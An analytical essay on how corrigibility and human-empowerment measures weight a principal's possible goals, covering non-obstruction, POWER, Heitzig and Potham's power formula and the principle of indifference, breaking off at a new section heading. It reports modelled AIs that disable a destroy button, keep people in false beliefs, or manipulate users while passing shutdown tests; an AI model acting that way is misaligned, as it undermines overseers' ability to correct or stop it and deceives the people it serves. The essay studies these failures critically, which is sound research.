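# Choosing the distribution over a principal's possible goals in measures of corrigibility

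## How corrigibility measures use a set of possible goals

An AI system is corrigible if it lets the people it serves correct it, change it or shut it down, without manipulating them. The principal is the person or group whom the AI should serve and whose corrections it should accept. Many proposed measures of corrigibility, or of something close to it, score how well the principal could achieve each of many different goals with the AI running, rather than how well the AI delivers the one thing the principal wants. They do this because the AI's designers do not know which goal the principal has.

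A measure of this kind needs a set of possible goals and usually weights on them. The designers choose both, either directly or by picking a procedure, and their choices can affect what the AI does. In the same situation, an AI that tries to score well can leave a decision to its principal under one set of weights and take the decision away under another.

The usual informal account of corrigibility comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, which *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) quotes in full. On this account, a corrigible AI at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It does not try to deceive or manipulate them. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least tells someone, and it keeps the programmers able to correct it even while it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.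 *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) reduces this to a single overriding objective, which is that the AI should empower its principal to guide, correct and control it. Power is always power to get something, so an account of the principal's power has to refer to goals.

A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. A goal is a function that scores outcomes; different papers call it a payoff, reward, utility or value function. Some papers use a simpler kind of goal, a set of states of the world that the principal would like to reach, which is equivalent to a function that scores those states 1 and all others 0. Attainable utility is the score an agent can expect to reach on a given goal, from a given situation, if it pursues that goal. It doesn't depend on whether the agent actually pursues the goal. For example, someone with a bicycle and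 a free afternoon has high attainable utility for visiting the next village and low attainable utility for crossing an ocean that afternoon, even if she would rather stay in and read.

### Why designers ask about many goals

Measuring an AI against the principal's actual goal, rather than a set of possible goals, would be circular, as Carey and Everitt explain. Their own conditions for human control contain the human's true utility function, and they concede that anyone who had that function could simply build an AI to maximise it, which would leave little use for instructions. Corrigibility should also protect people from errors in the AI's design, including a mistaken idea of what the principal wants, so it should not depend on the AI already having the right goal.

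Relying on a person's actual goals is also difficult in practice. Potham and Harms describe human values as tacit, dependent on context and still evolving. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give similar reasons: goals change, and observers often cannot identify them from behaviour. For example, a man who walks to the bakery every Saturday may want bread, exercise or a chat with the baker. So the AI in their design works only with possible goals and a model of what a person would do if they had each one, without any beliefs about which goal the person actually has.

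In one of the examples Potham and Harms give for training a corrigible model, an AI notices that the refrigerator door is open. Somebody may have forgotten to close it, or the principal may want the food to warm up, and the open door is some evidence for that. Closing the door by mistake does little harm, because the food is easy to warm later, but leaving it open by mistake lets the food spoil, which can't be undone. So the AI closes the door and then tells the principal, in case there was an urgent reason for having it open.

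The AI in this story compares its actions under two goals the principal might have, without working out what the principal actually wants. For each goal, it considers what the principal could still do after each action, and it finds that closing the door would hinder the principal only slightly under either. Most measures in this family make the same comparison numerically, with more goals.

### Non-obstruction

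Carey and Everitt credit the idea of non-obstruction to Alexander Turner, who in 2020 suggested it as an underlying reason for wanting AI systems to be corrigible. His setting is a game between a human and an AI. The human moves first and either turns the AI on or leaves it off. Play continues until it reaches an outcome, and a goal P assigns a number to that outcome.

The human would act differently for different goals, so the definition needs a function, pol, that takes a goal and returns a policy. If P is a love of tulips, pol(P) is how this human would go about getting tulips. Such a function is a goal-conditioned human policy. Write V_P(on) for the score on P that the human can expect by following pol(P) with the AI turned on, and V_P(off) for the score the human can expect by following pol(P) with the AI left off. Both numbers are attainable utilities. The AI is non-obstructive with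 respect to a set of goals S when

**V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every goal P in S.**

In words, turning the AI on makes the human worse off for no goal in the set.

The AI has a single policy here, which cannot depend directly on P because the human's goal is private. The human's policy does depend on P. If the AI steers to an outcome of its own choosing, the result is the same whatever the human wants. That suits people who wanted that outcome, but it obstructs everyone who could have reached one they liked better without the AI. The dependable way for a single AI policy to do well on many goals is to leave the human's actions some influence over the outcome. This is also the argument for corrigibility. A principal who can stop or redirect the AI can use their own knowledge of the goal, which the designers could not build in beforehand.

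Applying the inequality takes some judgment. In practice, the condition allows a small decrease, so that a tiny loss does not count against an AI. The scores also need a time horizon, such as a year. Some goals are unsuitable for S because every AI obstructs them, such as the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI. Since the inequality must hold for every goal in S, one badly chosen goal is enough to fail an otherwise helpful AI. V_P(off) must also reflect a reasonable picture of what people would do without the AI. If a catastrophe is about to happen anyway, V_P(off) is very low for nearly every P, and a harmful AI could pass the test by being no worse than the catastrophe.

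An AI can be corrigible or non-obstructive without being both. An AI that accepts every correction is literally corrigible, but it is still obstructive if it acts so fast that no correction arrives in time. Conversely, an AI that hid somewhere, replaced the little electricity it used and never bothered anybody would obstruct hardly any goals, though nobody could correct it. The inequality captures the benefit people hope to get from corrigibility, measured in outcomes regardless of the AI's intentions.

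Carey and Everitt give a version of the definition for shutdown. They list possible human utility functions and pair each with a change in the human's behaviour, because a person who comes to like a chatbot will probably also stop asking it to shut down. The AI is non-obstructive if, for each pair on the list, the human expects to do at least as well as if the AI had shut down. They describe this as a test of what would happen if the human changed their mind.

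Carey and Everitt call an AI obedient if it is certain to shut down when the human requests it, and a human vigilant if they request shutdown whenever letting the AI continue would be worse, in expectation, than stopping it. They prove that an AI is obedient and keeps its human vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change of goal and behaviour that leaves a vigilant human vigilant. The restriction to such changes is a substantive limit, and the result covers a single shutdown decision rather than corrections in general. Carey and Everitt also point out that an AI could make itself indispensable, so that shutting it down would cause harm, and still pass the test. Within these limits, the result is useful because it ties a condition about many hypothetical goals to two properties that a designer can state without listing any goals, although vigilance still depends on what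 the human actually values.

In the running example, a chatbot's training rewards it for the time people spend talking to it. One possible policy for the chatbot is to manipulate the user and then do the opposite of what the user asks. This policy can still serve the user's existing goal, because the chatbot works out what the user values and shuts down in the right cases. But if the user cared only about obedience, their expected utility would be −1 with this chatbot and 0 if they shut it down. A measure based only on the user's actual goal would miss this failure, because it appears only under a goal the user does not have.

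### The graph of attainable utility

Turner also draws the condition as a graph. The horizontal axis shows possible goals, such as human values, making paperclips, painting things blue and torturing people. The vertical axis shows the human's attainable utility. One line represents the situation with the AI off, and another the situation with it on. The "off" line is nearly flat, because people who try can make moderate progress on most things, with a slight rise at human values. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to S when the "on" line is never below the "off" line at any goal in S.

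The shape of the "on" line depends on the AI. An AI that maximises paperclips produces a tall spike at paperclips and a line close to zero everywhere else, because it takes the resources that any other goal would need. Turner imagines another AI that is very good at helping people paint things blue, gives modest help with most other goals, and refuses to allow torture. Its line peaks at blue paint, sits a little above the "off" line for most goals, and dips sharply at torture. This AI passes the test unless S includes torture. Few people would think the dip makes the AI worse, so S should probably not include every goal that somebody could conceivably have.

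The shape of the graph also depends on pol, the human's policy. A paperclip maximiser ruins nearly every goal for people who cannot stop it, but for humans far more capable than the machine it would be a nuisance, and the two lines would almost coincide. The graph therefore describes an AI together with a particular principal, and a designer who misjudges what the principal can do will draw it incorrectly.

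Goals don't naturally lie along a line, so the person drawing the graph decides how much of the horizontal axis each goal gets. These widths don't affect non-obstruction, because stretching or squeezing the axis cannot move one line below the other. They matter a great deal when the graph is summarized in one number, such as the average height of the "on" line or the area between the two lines, because they then act as weights on the goals, even if nobody intended them to. For example, if torture gets half the width, an AI that refuses to allow it looks very bad.

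### Power as an average

In this literature, power is average attainable utility over a goal distribution, which is a set of weights on the goals that add up to 1. If D is the distribution and s is the situation, the principal's power is the average of the attainable utility V_P(s) over goals P drawn from D.

The best-known formal version concerns the power of an AI agent rather than that of its principal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a view they find among philosophers, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent each goal by a reward function R, which gives every state of the world a number, and they write V*_R(s) for the most reward the agent can expect to collect from state s onwards. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Their definition, in simplified notation, is

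**POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over R of [V*_R(s) − R(s)].**

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't control. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. To measure how empowered a principal is, we put the principal in the agent's place and, since people make mistakes, replace the best possible play with the play that pol predicts.

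In one of their examples each state gets a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck for good in a dead end then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can go to either of two states and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. More options, more power, which is what one would hope for. But Turner and colleagues note straight away that POWER "is sensitive to choice of distribution". Put all the weight on one reward function that pays only for being in the dead end, and the dead end has the highest POWER of any state. (They go on to prove results that hold for most distributions, and those theorems need a discussion of their own.)

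If turning on the AI does not lower attainable utility for any goal in S, it cannot lower the principal's power, which is the average attainable utility over those goals, whatever their weights. The converse fails for any one distribution. Suppose that turning on an AI raises attainable utility by 0.5 for one goal and lowers it by 0.2 for another. With equal weights, the principal's power rises by 0.15, but a principal who holds the second goal is worse off. The AI is guaranteed to obstruct nobody in the set only if power rises or stays the same under *every* distribution, including those that put all the weight on a single goal.

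### Which goals count, and how much each counts

Anyone who builds a measure of this kind therefore has to decide which goals count and, if the measure is an average, how much weight each one gets. Non-obstruction requires only the first decision, because an AI fails the test if it fails for any one of the goals that count. In an average, the two decisions overlap, since leaving a goal out is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

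Heitzig and Potham are unusually explicit about what a goal is and which goals to include. They define a goal as a set of states in which the person would count the goal as attained. Their coverage axiom requires every state of the world to fulfil at least one goal in the set of possible goals, because a person might turn out to want any state and the measure should leave none out. An earlier paper in the same line of work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), requires a set of goals wide enough to cover all possible trajectories, meaning whole courses that events might take, with each trajectory fulfilling exactly one goal. It adds the practical reason that designers could take such a set from general statistics about the world and human goals, of the sort that language models already encode, without data on any particular person.

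A neutrality axiom settles how much each goal counts. A person's power may depend only on how capabilities spread over the set of goals, so swapping which goal is easy and which is hard changes nothing. No goal gets special treatment for being noble, or common, or easy to describe. Together with some further axioms this leads Heitzig and Potham to the formula

**power = log₂ of the sum, over all goals g in the set, of C(g)^ζ,**

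where C(g) is the person's discounted probability of attaining g, and ζ is a number above 1 that makes one reliable option worth more than two shaky ones. They argue for ζ = 2. This is a logarithm of a sum rather than a plain average, but for a fixed set of goals that changes little about the role of the weights. A person who can attain any one of eight different goals for certain has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power.

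The formula's result also depends on individuation, meaning how finely the measure distinguishes outcomes or goals. Every extra goal that a person can attain adds to the sum, so if a designer splits one attainable goal into several finer ones, each of them attainable, the person's measured power rises even though their life has not changed. A small example shows that individuation can change what an AI does.

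### A town with one building to put up

A town has one vacant plot, which could become a garden, a workshop or a library. The principal has a view about which would be best, but the AI does not know what it is. The AI has three available actions.

If the AI takes the action Leave, the principal can choose the garden, the library or the workshop. If it takes Expand, it prepares the plot so that the principal can choose among six versions of the workshop but can no longer choose the garden or the library. If it takes Decide, it builds the library itself.

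The principal's attempts to build fail a quarter of the time, and the AI's never fail. A failed attempt leaves a mess worth 0 on every goal. An action's score is the principal's attainable utility for each possible goal, averaged over a goal distribution. The AI takes the action with the highest score.

**In case (a), every distinct outcome gets its own score.** A goal is a list of these scores, each drawn independently and uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. The six versions of the workshop are six distinct outcomes. A principal who can choose among n options takes the one with the highest score. The chance that all n scores fall below x is xⁿ, so the expected highest score is n/(n + 1). This gives 1/2 for one option and 2/3 for two, as Turner and colleagues found.

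Leave offers three options, and the best of them is worth 3/4 on average. The principal succeeds three times in four, so the expected score is 0.75 × 3/4 = 0.563. Expand offers six options, which raises the expected score to 0.75 × 6/7 = 0.643. Decide gives the principal one outcome that nobody chose for its score, with no risk of failure, so the expected score is 0.5. The AI chooses Expand because it has the highest expected score.

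**In case (b), all versions of the workshop share one score**, and everything else stays the same. Six workshops are then no better than one, because they all score the same under any given goal. Expand falls to 0.75 × 1/2 = 0.375, while Leave stays at 0.563 and Decide at 0.5, so the AI takes Leave.

This case is a proxy for a preference for simple goals, since a goal that treats all workshops alike takes fewer words to describe than one that ranks six of them. A full simplicity weighting would need a language for describing goals, and would weight each goal by the length of its description. This case instead gives each kind of building a random score between 0 and 1, and most such numbers have no short description.

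**Case (c): the principal probably wants the library.** There are now only three goals, each of which gives one kind of building a score of 1 and everything else 0. The library goal has a weight of 0.8, perhaps because the AI has read the letters page of the local newspaper, and the garden and workshop goals have weights of 0.1 each. Decide always satisfies the library goal and never the others, so its average score is 0.8. Leave lets the principal pursue whichever building they want and get it three times in four, so it scores 0.75 on every goal and on average. Expand helps only if the principal wanted a workshop, and then only three times in four, so its average score is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The AI chooses Decide because it has the highest average score.

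| Action | (a) every outcome scored separately | (b) workshops share a score | (c) 0.8 on the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.563 | **0.563** | 0.75 |
| Expand | **0.643** | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| Decide | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.8** |

A different action ranks first under each distribution, although the plot, the principal's rate of failure and the AI's abilities are the same in all three columns.

Expand wins in case (a) only because there are so many versions of the workshop. With three versions it would tie with Leave at 0.563, and with four it would win with 0.6. It would also win if the principal never failed, by 0.857 to 0.75. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much the workshops differ. If the six versions are a smithy, a bakery, a pottery and so on, people may well care which one they get, and the extra choice is worth something, though it may not make up for losing the garden and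 the library. If they differ only in the colour of the door, the AI has closed off two real alternatives for no benefit. The scores are the same in both situations because the count is six in each.

Decide wins in case (c) for a different reason. Its score is the library's weight, while Leave scores 0.75 whatever weights the designers choose, because the principal always tries to build the right building and succeeds 75% of the time. So Decide scores higher when the library's weight is above 0.75, which means the AI is more confident about what the principal wants than the principal is reliable at getting it. With equal weights of one third, Leave would win by 0.75 to 0.333. If the principal never failed, Leave would score 1, and no confidence short of certainty would justify building the library unasked.

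If the weights are right, Decide does slightly better, giving 80% of principals exactly what they want, compared with 75% under Leave. But Decide can do much worse if the AI has misread the town. If the real chance that the principal wants a library is one in three, Decide's average falls to 0.333, while Leave's stays at 0.75. A principal who wanted a garden gets nothing from Decide and cannot correct this later, whereas the AI's mistaken belief does no harm under Leave.

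Non-obstruction treats the town differently. We use Leave as the baseline, corresponding to "AI off", and consider the three goals of case (c) one at a time.

| Action | Wants a garden | Wants a workshop | Wants a library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave (baseline) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Expand | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Decide | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Expand matches the baseline for the workshop and falls below it for the garden and the library. Decide exceeds the baseline for the library and falls below it for the other two. Only Leave is non-obstructive for all three kinds of goal, and it passes trivially because it is the baseline. The weights of 0.8 and 0.1 don't affect this result, and raising the library's weight to 0.99 would change nothing in the table. The result would change if the designers were so sure of the library that they dropped the garden and the workshop from S. Decide would then pass, scoring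 1 against the baseline's 0.75.

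## Giving every possible goal equal weight

In the town example, the AI built the library because its weights reflected a belief about what the principal wanted. An AI that weights every goal equally has no such belief to act on. Heitzig and Potham have developed this option in the most detail, in papers from August 2025 and August 2026, and their version is the strongest case for it. Their AI aims to increase people's power to achieve all the goals they might have, without trying to guess anyone's actual goal. Their working hypothesis is that such an AI would be useful as well as safe.

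Their formula for power, the logarithm of a sum over goals, gives a sensible result in the town example if the garden, the workshop and the library count as one goal each. Decide makes one goal certain and the other two impossible, so the principal's power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Leave gives the principal a 0.75 chance at each of the three, so the power is log₂(3 × 0.75²) ≈ 0.75 bits. The AI therefore leaves the plot alone, and the number of letters about libraries in the newspaper doesn't affect that choice.

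*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) ties equal weights directly to corrigibility. Heitzig and Potham want the AI to be ready for correction at any time, so they have it assume that people's goals may change at any moment, with new goals drawn uniformly from the set of possible goals. An AI that plans this way has a reason to keep other options open even after receiving an order.

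Equal weights also remove one motive for manipulation. The AI's score doesn't depend on which goal the principal has, so the AI gains nothing by persuading the principal to adopt an easier one.

### From goals to bits

The formula starts from C(g), the person's capability to attain a goal g. C(g) is 1 if the world is already in one of the states that make up g, and 0 if events have ended in any other state. Otherwise it is γ times the expected value of C(g) one step later, where γ is slightly below 1 so that slower success counts for less. Suppose the bakery is three steps away, a man who wants to go there arrives with probability 0.8, and γ is 0.99. His capability for that goal is 0.8 × 0.99³ ≈ 0.78. The 0.8 comes from the goal-conditioned human policy, so a person's mistakes and bad habits lower the figure. Heitzig and Potham admit that their axioms don't fully determine this rule and that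 they picked the simplest one that fits.

The next step is to combine the capabilities for all the goals into one number. Heitzig and Potham prove that a short list of axioms leaves almost no freedom here:

- Neutrality, as before, treats all goals alike. If power also rises continuously with each capability, if goals that are equally attainable in two situations never affect which situation ranks higher, and if adding an unreachable goal changes nothing, then power must depend on a plain sum with one term per goal.
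- Moving capability from a goal that is hard to attain to one that is easier must increase power. This makes each term curve upwards.
- Discounting every capability by the same factor must not change which of two situations ranks higher. Together with the previous axiom, this makes each term C(g)^ζ with ζ above 1.
- If a person's life splits into two parts that don't affect each other, the power in the two parts must add up. This produces the logarithm.

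A ζ above 1 rewards reliability. For example, one person can choose between two outcomes and is certain to get the one they choose, while another can choose among four goals but has only a 1/2 chance of achieving the one they choose. With ζ = 1, the sum for each person is 2. With ζ = 2, the first person's sum is still 2, which is one bit, but the second person's is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which is zero bits.

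The argument for setting ζ at exactly 2 is more aesthetic. If there are eight mutually exclusive goals, someone who can bring about any of them for certain has 3 bits. If the same outcome happens whatever the person does, the result is 0 bits. If chance picks one of the eight and the person has no influence, the formula gives (1 − ζ) × 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham describe this last case as nature having all the power and the person having none. They would like its value to be −3 bits, to mirror the first case, and only ζ = 2 gives that value. This is a reasonable way to fix a free parameter, but it is not evidence that people value reliability at this rate.

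### What the AI would do

Heitzig and Potham work out the AI's behaviour in several small models. In one of them, the AI decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. With k options, the person picks the one she wants with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. A longer menu serves more goals, but it also makes each of them harder to attain. Power is highest at about

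**k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).**

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this comes to 19 options.

| Options on the menu | Chance of getting the one she wants | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.80 |
| 19 | 0.53 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 1.51 |

This AI eventually stops adding options, unlike one that maximised channel capacity, a measure that leaves goals out. But it may stop too late. At the menu length that is optimal under the model, the person fails to get what she wants almost half the time. The optimal length is also very sensitive to β. The 2025 paper suggests a range for β of about 3 to 7, and at β = 7 the best menu has nearly 1,100 items. The model includes the risk of choosing badly from a long list but not the effort of reading it.

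Another model concerns confirmation. A person wants the AI to do either A or B, gives the wrong answer a tenth of the time, and has a γ of 0.99. If the AI obeys at once, the person's capability for each goal is 0.99 × 0.9 ≈ 0.89. If the AI asks "are you sure?" once, and starts again whenever the two answers differ, the capability rises to about 0.96. Asking twice catches slightly more errors but takes longer, and the figure falls back a little. So the AI asks once and then obeys. It does have to obey eventually, because a person whose orders the AI never carries out can attain neither goal. (In the 2025 version the AI asks twice, because that calculation doesn't discount the time taken by the first round of questions.)

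The result about off switches is less comfortable. A person has y bits of power while the AI is running and only x bits, where x < y, while it is off. The AI can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. Being able to choose whether to pause the AI adds one bit to the person's power, and having both buttons adds two. But the AI expects the person to use the buttons now and then, and the person loses the AI's help temporarily if it is paused and permanently if it is destroyed.

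For most parameter values, the AI enables the pause button and disables the destroy button. With y = 100, x = 90 and a discount factor of 0.99 for the AI, it enables the pause button as long as it expects the person to press it in fewer than about one step in eleven. It enables the destroy button only if the chance of a press is below roughly one in a thousand per step.

This is only part of what people usually mean by corrigibility. An AI that disables the button for destroying it does not tolerate every attempt to turn it off. The neutrality axiom is partly responsible, because it makes getting rid of the AI one possible goal among many. Under equal weights, the designers can't give that goal special status, even though they might have good reasons to.

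Equal weights do nothing to prevent some kinds of manipulation. In an example from the 2025 paper, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If each wrongly expects the other to defect, both cooperate, and each attains their goal with probability 3/4. If their expectations are correct, one attains their goal with probability 1 and the other with probability 1/3. The AI's full objective, which combines the power of everyone affected, favours the more equal result, so the AI may prefer to leave both people with false beliefs. Changing the weights would not help, because each person in the example has only one possible goal.

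### The gridworld test

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* also contains an experiment in a gridworld, a small simulated floor plan that agents cross one cell at a time. A simulated human wants to reach a green square but is blocked by a locked door that only the robot can open. The robot doesn't know about the green square. It gives equal weight to every possible goal in its set, which has one goal for each open cell.

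In training, the robot first learned a model of how the human would walk to each possible cell. It then learned its own behaviour, with the human's power as its only reward. Heitzig and Potham ran the training five times with different random seeds, and each time the robot learned to fetch the key, carry it to the door, unlock the door and then step aside to let the human through. The last step is the most interesting, because a robot standing in the doorway would block the human just as well as the lock did.

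The experiment shows that the robot can learn a useful sequence of actions from this objective without any information about the human's actual goal. It provides very little evidence about whether the weights should be equal, because opening the door and stepping aside makes cells on the far side reachable and needn't put any other cell out of reach. Almost any weights that gave the far side some importance would favour the same behaviour. Testing the weights would require a layout in which the robot had to close off one region to open another. The problem of deciding what counts as one goal also doesn't arise in the grid, because the floor plan is already divided into cells.

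The human in this test also never has to give anything up. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which trains assistants on a related measure, says that perhaps the main safety risk of its approach is that empowerment can conflict with a person's goal when pursuing that goal limits their ability to pursue other goals. For example, a man who wants to sell his boat to pay for a wedding is choosing to give up other options.

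Heitzig and Potham's test used a single layout with a single human. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, generated many gridworlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's influence over future states, without any model of the user's goals. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less influence than under a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the layouts. This doesn't refute Heitzig and Potham, because Yang and colleagues used a different measure of power and their assistant counted only the user's. Heitzig and Potham's objective covers everyone and gives extra protection to people with little power. But the result does show that a test with one layout and one human can miss effects on other people and differences between layouts.

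In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham check unequal weights once, in a pencil-and-paper model. The AI divides money between two people, who can spend it on setting features of the world the way they want them. Heitzig and Potham tried weights that favour goals involving few features, and then weights that strongly favour goals involving many. The AI split the money evenly in both cases. This gives some reassurance about fairness between people, but the symmetry of the model largely explains the result, because both people have the same goals with the same weights. The choice of weights matters more when the AI has to trade one of a person's goals against another.

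### What counts as one goal?

Suppose a town can afford to keep either its music building or its sports ground. The designers' list of possible goals has seven entries for music, such as singing in a choir, playing in a brass band and learning the piano, but only one for sport. Everyone who uses either place achieves their goal. Keeping only the music building is worth log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits and keeping only the sports ground is worth log₂ 1 = 0 bits, so the AI keeps the music building.

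If the designers had written "music" as one entry and divided sport into football, tennis, swimming and four others, the numbers would swap and the AI would choose the sports ground. With one entry each, the two options tie at 0 bits. The town is the same in every case. The effect can also outweigh reliability, which the formula is supposed to reward. Under the first list, the AI would still choose a music building where people succeed only 40% of the time over a sports ground where they always succeed, because 7 × 0.4² = 1.12 is more than 1.

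The neutrality axiom applies only once the list of goals exists, so it can't correct an uneven list. If a list has seven kinds of music and one kind of sport, the axiom gives each entry equal weight, and music gets seven times the weight of sport. The 2025 paper's rule of one goal per course of events stops designers from listing both "music" and "choir" and counting the singers twice, but it allows this list.

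Splitting goals more finely does not change the ranking of situations if every goal is split evenly. For example, if the designers split every goal into ten equally attainable ones, a person's power rises by log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits in every situation. Adding impossible goals to the list has no effect. But splitting some attainable goals more finely than others can distort the ranking, and any list that people write, or extract from a language model, will probably do that because we have more words for some parts of life than for others.

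Uneven splitting can also make an AI harder to pause. In the model with the two buttons, the AI's help was worth ten bits. Suppose the designers now describe everything the AI helps with in more detail, so that each goal that needs its help becomes about a thousand goals, and they leave the rest of the list alone. That adds about ten bits to y and nothing to x. The person's life is the same, but the AI's help now appears to be worth twenty bits, and the highest rate of presses at which the pause button stays enabled falls from about one in eleven steps to about one in 24.

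One possible repair is to assign equal weights in stages, giving half to music and half to sport, then a seventh of the music half to each kind of music. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap did something like this for probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains that his favoured rule gives equal weight to each broad pattern the facts could form, then divides that weight among the detailed ways of producing the pattern. In the town, weighting in stages restores the tie, but it breaks neutrality because a choir now counts for less than a sports ground. Someone also still has to decide that the broad categories are music and sport rather than, for example, indoor and outdoor.

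There is also no uniform distribution over an infinite list of goals, such as writing a story of exactly one word, two words, three words and so on. If every goal has the same weight above zero, the total passes 1 after finitely many goals, and if every goal has a weight of zero, the total is zero. Heitzig and Potham don't need weights that add up to 1, because they use a plain sum, and they also assume a world with finitely many states. With infinitely many goals, though, the sum can be infinite both before and after the AI acts, which leaves nothing to compare, so the designers have to end the list somewhere.

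### The principle of indifference

Philosophers know this problem from probability theory. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the name "principle of indifference" to the rule that we should assign alternatives equal probabilities if we have no reason to favour any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem using the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. Indifference over lengths gives a probability of 1/2 that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot. But the faces of such a cube have an area of at most a quarter of a square foot, so indifference over areas gives 1/4, and indifference over volumes gives 1/8.

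When every goal gets equal weight, the AI's preference can depend on how the designers divide up the possible goals. Suppose a principal wants a square pond with sides of up to ten metres, and the AI has to rule out either the ponds with sides under five metres or the larger ones. If the designers divide the possible ponds into four equal ranges of length, two goals are small ponds and two are large, so the AI has no preference. If they use four equal ranges of area, each spanning 25 square metres, one goal is a small pond and three are large. Keeping the large ponds is then worth 1.6 bits and keeping the small ones is worth 0 bits, so the AI prefers to rule out the small ponds.

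The most famous example is from Joseph Bertrand, who asked for the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. He got 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether he gave equal weight to every angle of the chord, every distance from the centre or every position of its midpoint. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) contains a proof that every answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with the principle. *Are quantum measurements universal?* (2026) concludes more generally that indifference "cannot produce a notion of size out of nothing". Somebody has to supply a way of measuring the size of each group of possibilities before we can apply the principle.

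*Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that this problem can affect finite lists, such as a list of goals, as well as lengths, angles and other continuous quantities, because a finite list may not be the right set of outcomes to treat equally. In *Problems for Probability*, the philosopher of science John Norton gives an example with thirteen squares arranged in a diamond, in rows of one, three, five, three and one. Somebody has picked a square and we don't know how. If each of the five rows is equally likely, the single squares at the top and bottom each have a probability of 1/5. Both are in the middle column, so that column has a probability of at least 2/5. But the columns have the same sizes as the rows, and if we treat the columns equally instead, the middle column has a probability of 1/5.

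Defenders of the principle can point to cases where it works. If a prize is behind one of three doors, 1/3 is a good answer for each door, and nobody worries about other ways of dividing up the doors. Some choices that an AI faces may be like that, for example when a person has to press one of three labelled buttons. But the things a person might want don't come already divided into separate options that can be counted.

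Heitzig and Potham could also reply that their sum isn't a probability. They count goals in order to treat them even-handedly, and don't claim that a person is as likely to want one thing as another. This distinction is fair, and it means their formula doesn't lead to a contradiction about beliefs. But the sum still depends on which goals are listed, as the town shows. The AI also uses probabilities when it works out what one person can attain, because it has to predict what everybody else will do. It does this by averaging over their possible goals, with uniform draws in the 2025 version. If the list has seven kinds of music and one of sport, the AI will predict that seven out of eight neighbours are on their way to the music building, so it is in effect acting on a rather strange belief about their goals, even if it forms no such beliefs elsewhere.

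### Making every state a goal

Heitzig and Potham recognise the problem. In an appendix to the 2026 paper, they write that the need to specify a set of goals can lead to distortion and manipulation, because the list may contain many more variants of some goals than of others, or may contain some goals that are much broader than others. Their remedy is to do without a separate list. The AI already has a model of the world with a set of possible states, so each state can simply count as one goal. If no two paths through the model lead to the same state, and the person heads for each goal one step at a time, power then follows from a rule that needs no list of goals:

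**2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ × the sum, over next states s′, of p(s′)^ζ × 2^I(s′).**

Here I(s) is the person's power in state s, and p(s′) is the probability that the person reaches s′ next if they try to. The 1 stands for the current state, which the person has already reached. If paths in the model do meet, Heitzig and Potham use the same rule and treat each possible continuation of events as a goal.

Treating each state in a world model as a possible goal removes the need for a list of goals that someone could tamper with. Designers can also judge a world model by how well it predicts events, whereas it's hard to say what would make a list of goals correct. But the number of goals now depends on how finely the model divides the world into states. A model with seven states for different kinds of music and one for sport produces the same result as the old list.

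Measured power also depends on how time is described. If every state along the way counts as a goal, a long and eventful life with no freedom can score quite well. For example, a person with no choices who passes through ten further states in a fixed order is certain to attain ten goals. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, the rule gives this person about 3.3 bits of power, more than the 2.8 bits for a free choice among seven kinds of music. The 2025 paper blocks this result by requiring that each course of events fulfil exactly one goal. The whole sequence then attains a single goal, which is worth at most 0 bits.

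Heitzig and Potham considered single-state goals in 2025 but decided against them. They wrote in a footnote to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* that such a goal set "would not behave well under world model refinements". If engineers refine the model so that it distinguishes more states, people's measured power changes, and the AI's behaviour may change with it. The 2026 appendix doesn't explain why this concern would no longer apply.

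Norton discusses the equivalent move in probability theory, applying indifference only to the finest possible division of the outcomes. He objects that often there is no finest division, as with the colours of the spectrum, or there are several conflicting candidates. A finite world model does have a finest division, but only because its builders or the training process stopped at some level of detail. So the remedy mostly moves the choice into the world model. I think this is still better than a handwritten list, since a model built for prediction wasn't built to favour anyone's interests. But the details that help prediction can be quite different from the ones people care about. A model might need thousands of states for the traffic on the ring road and only one for whether two sisters are on speaking terms, and an AI that counts states would then put far more effort into the traffic.

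Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI could instead learn the weights from evidence about people, though it would then no longer be free of beliefs about their goals. They also warn that choices about how detailed the model is and which goals it includes could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, and they ask for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

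## Weighting goals by simplicity, fixed in advance

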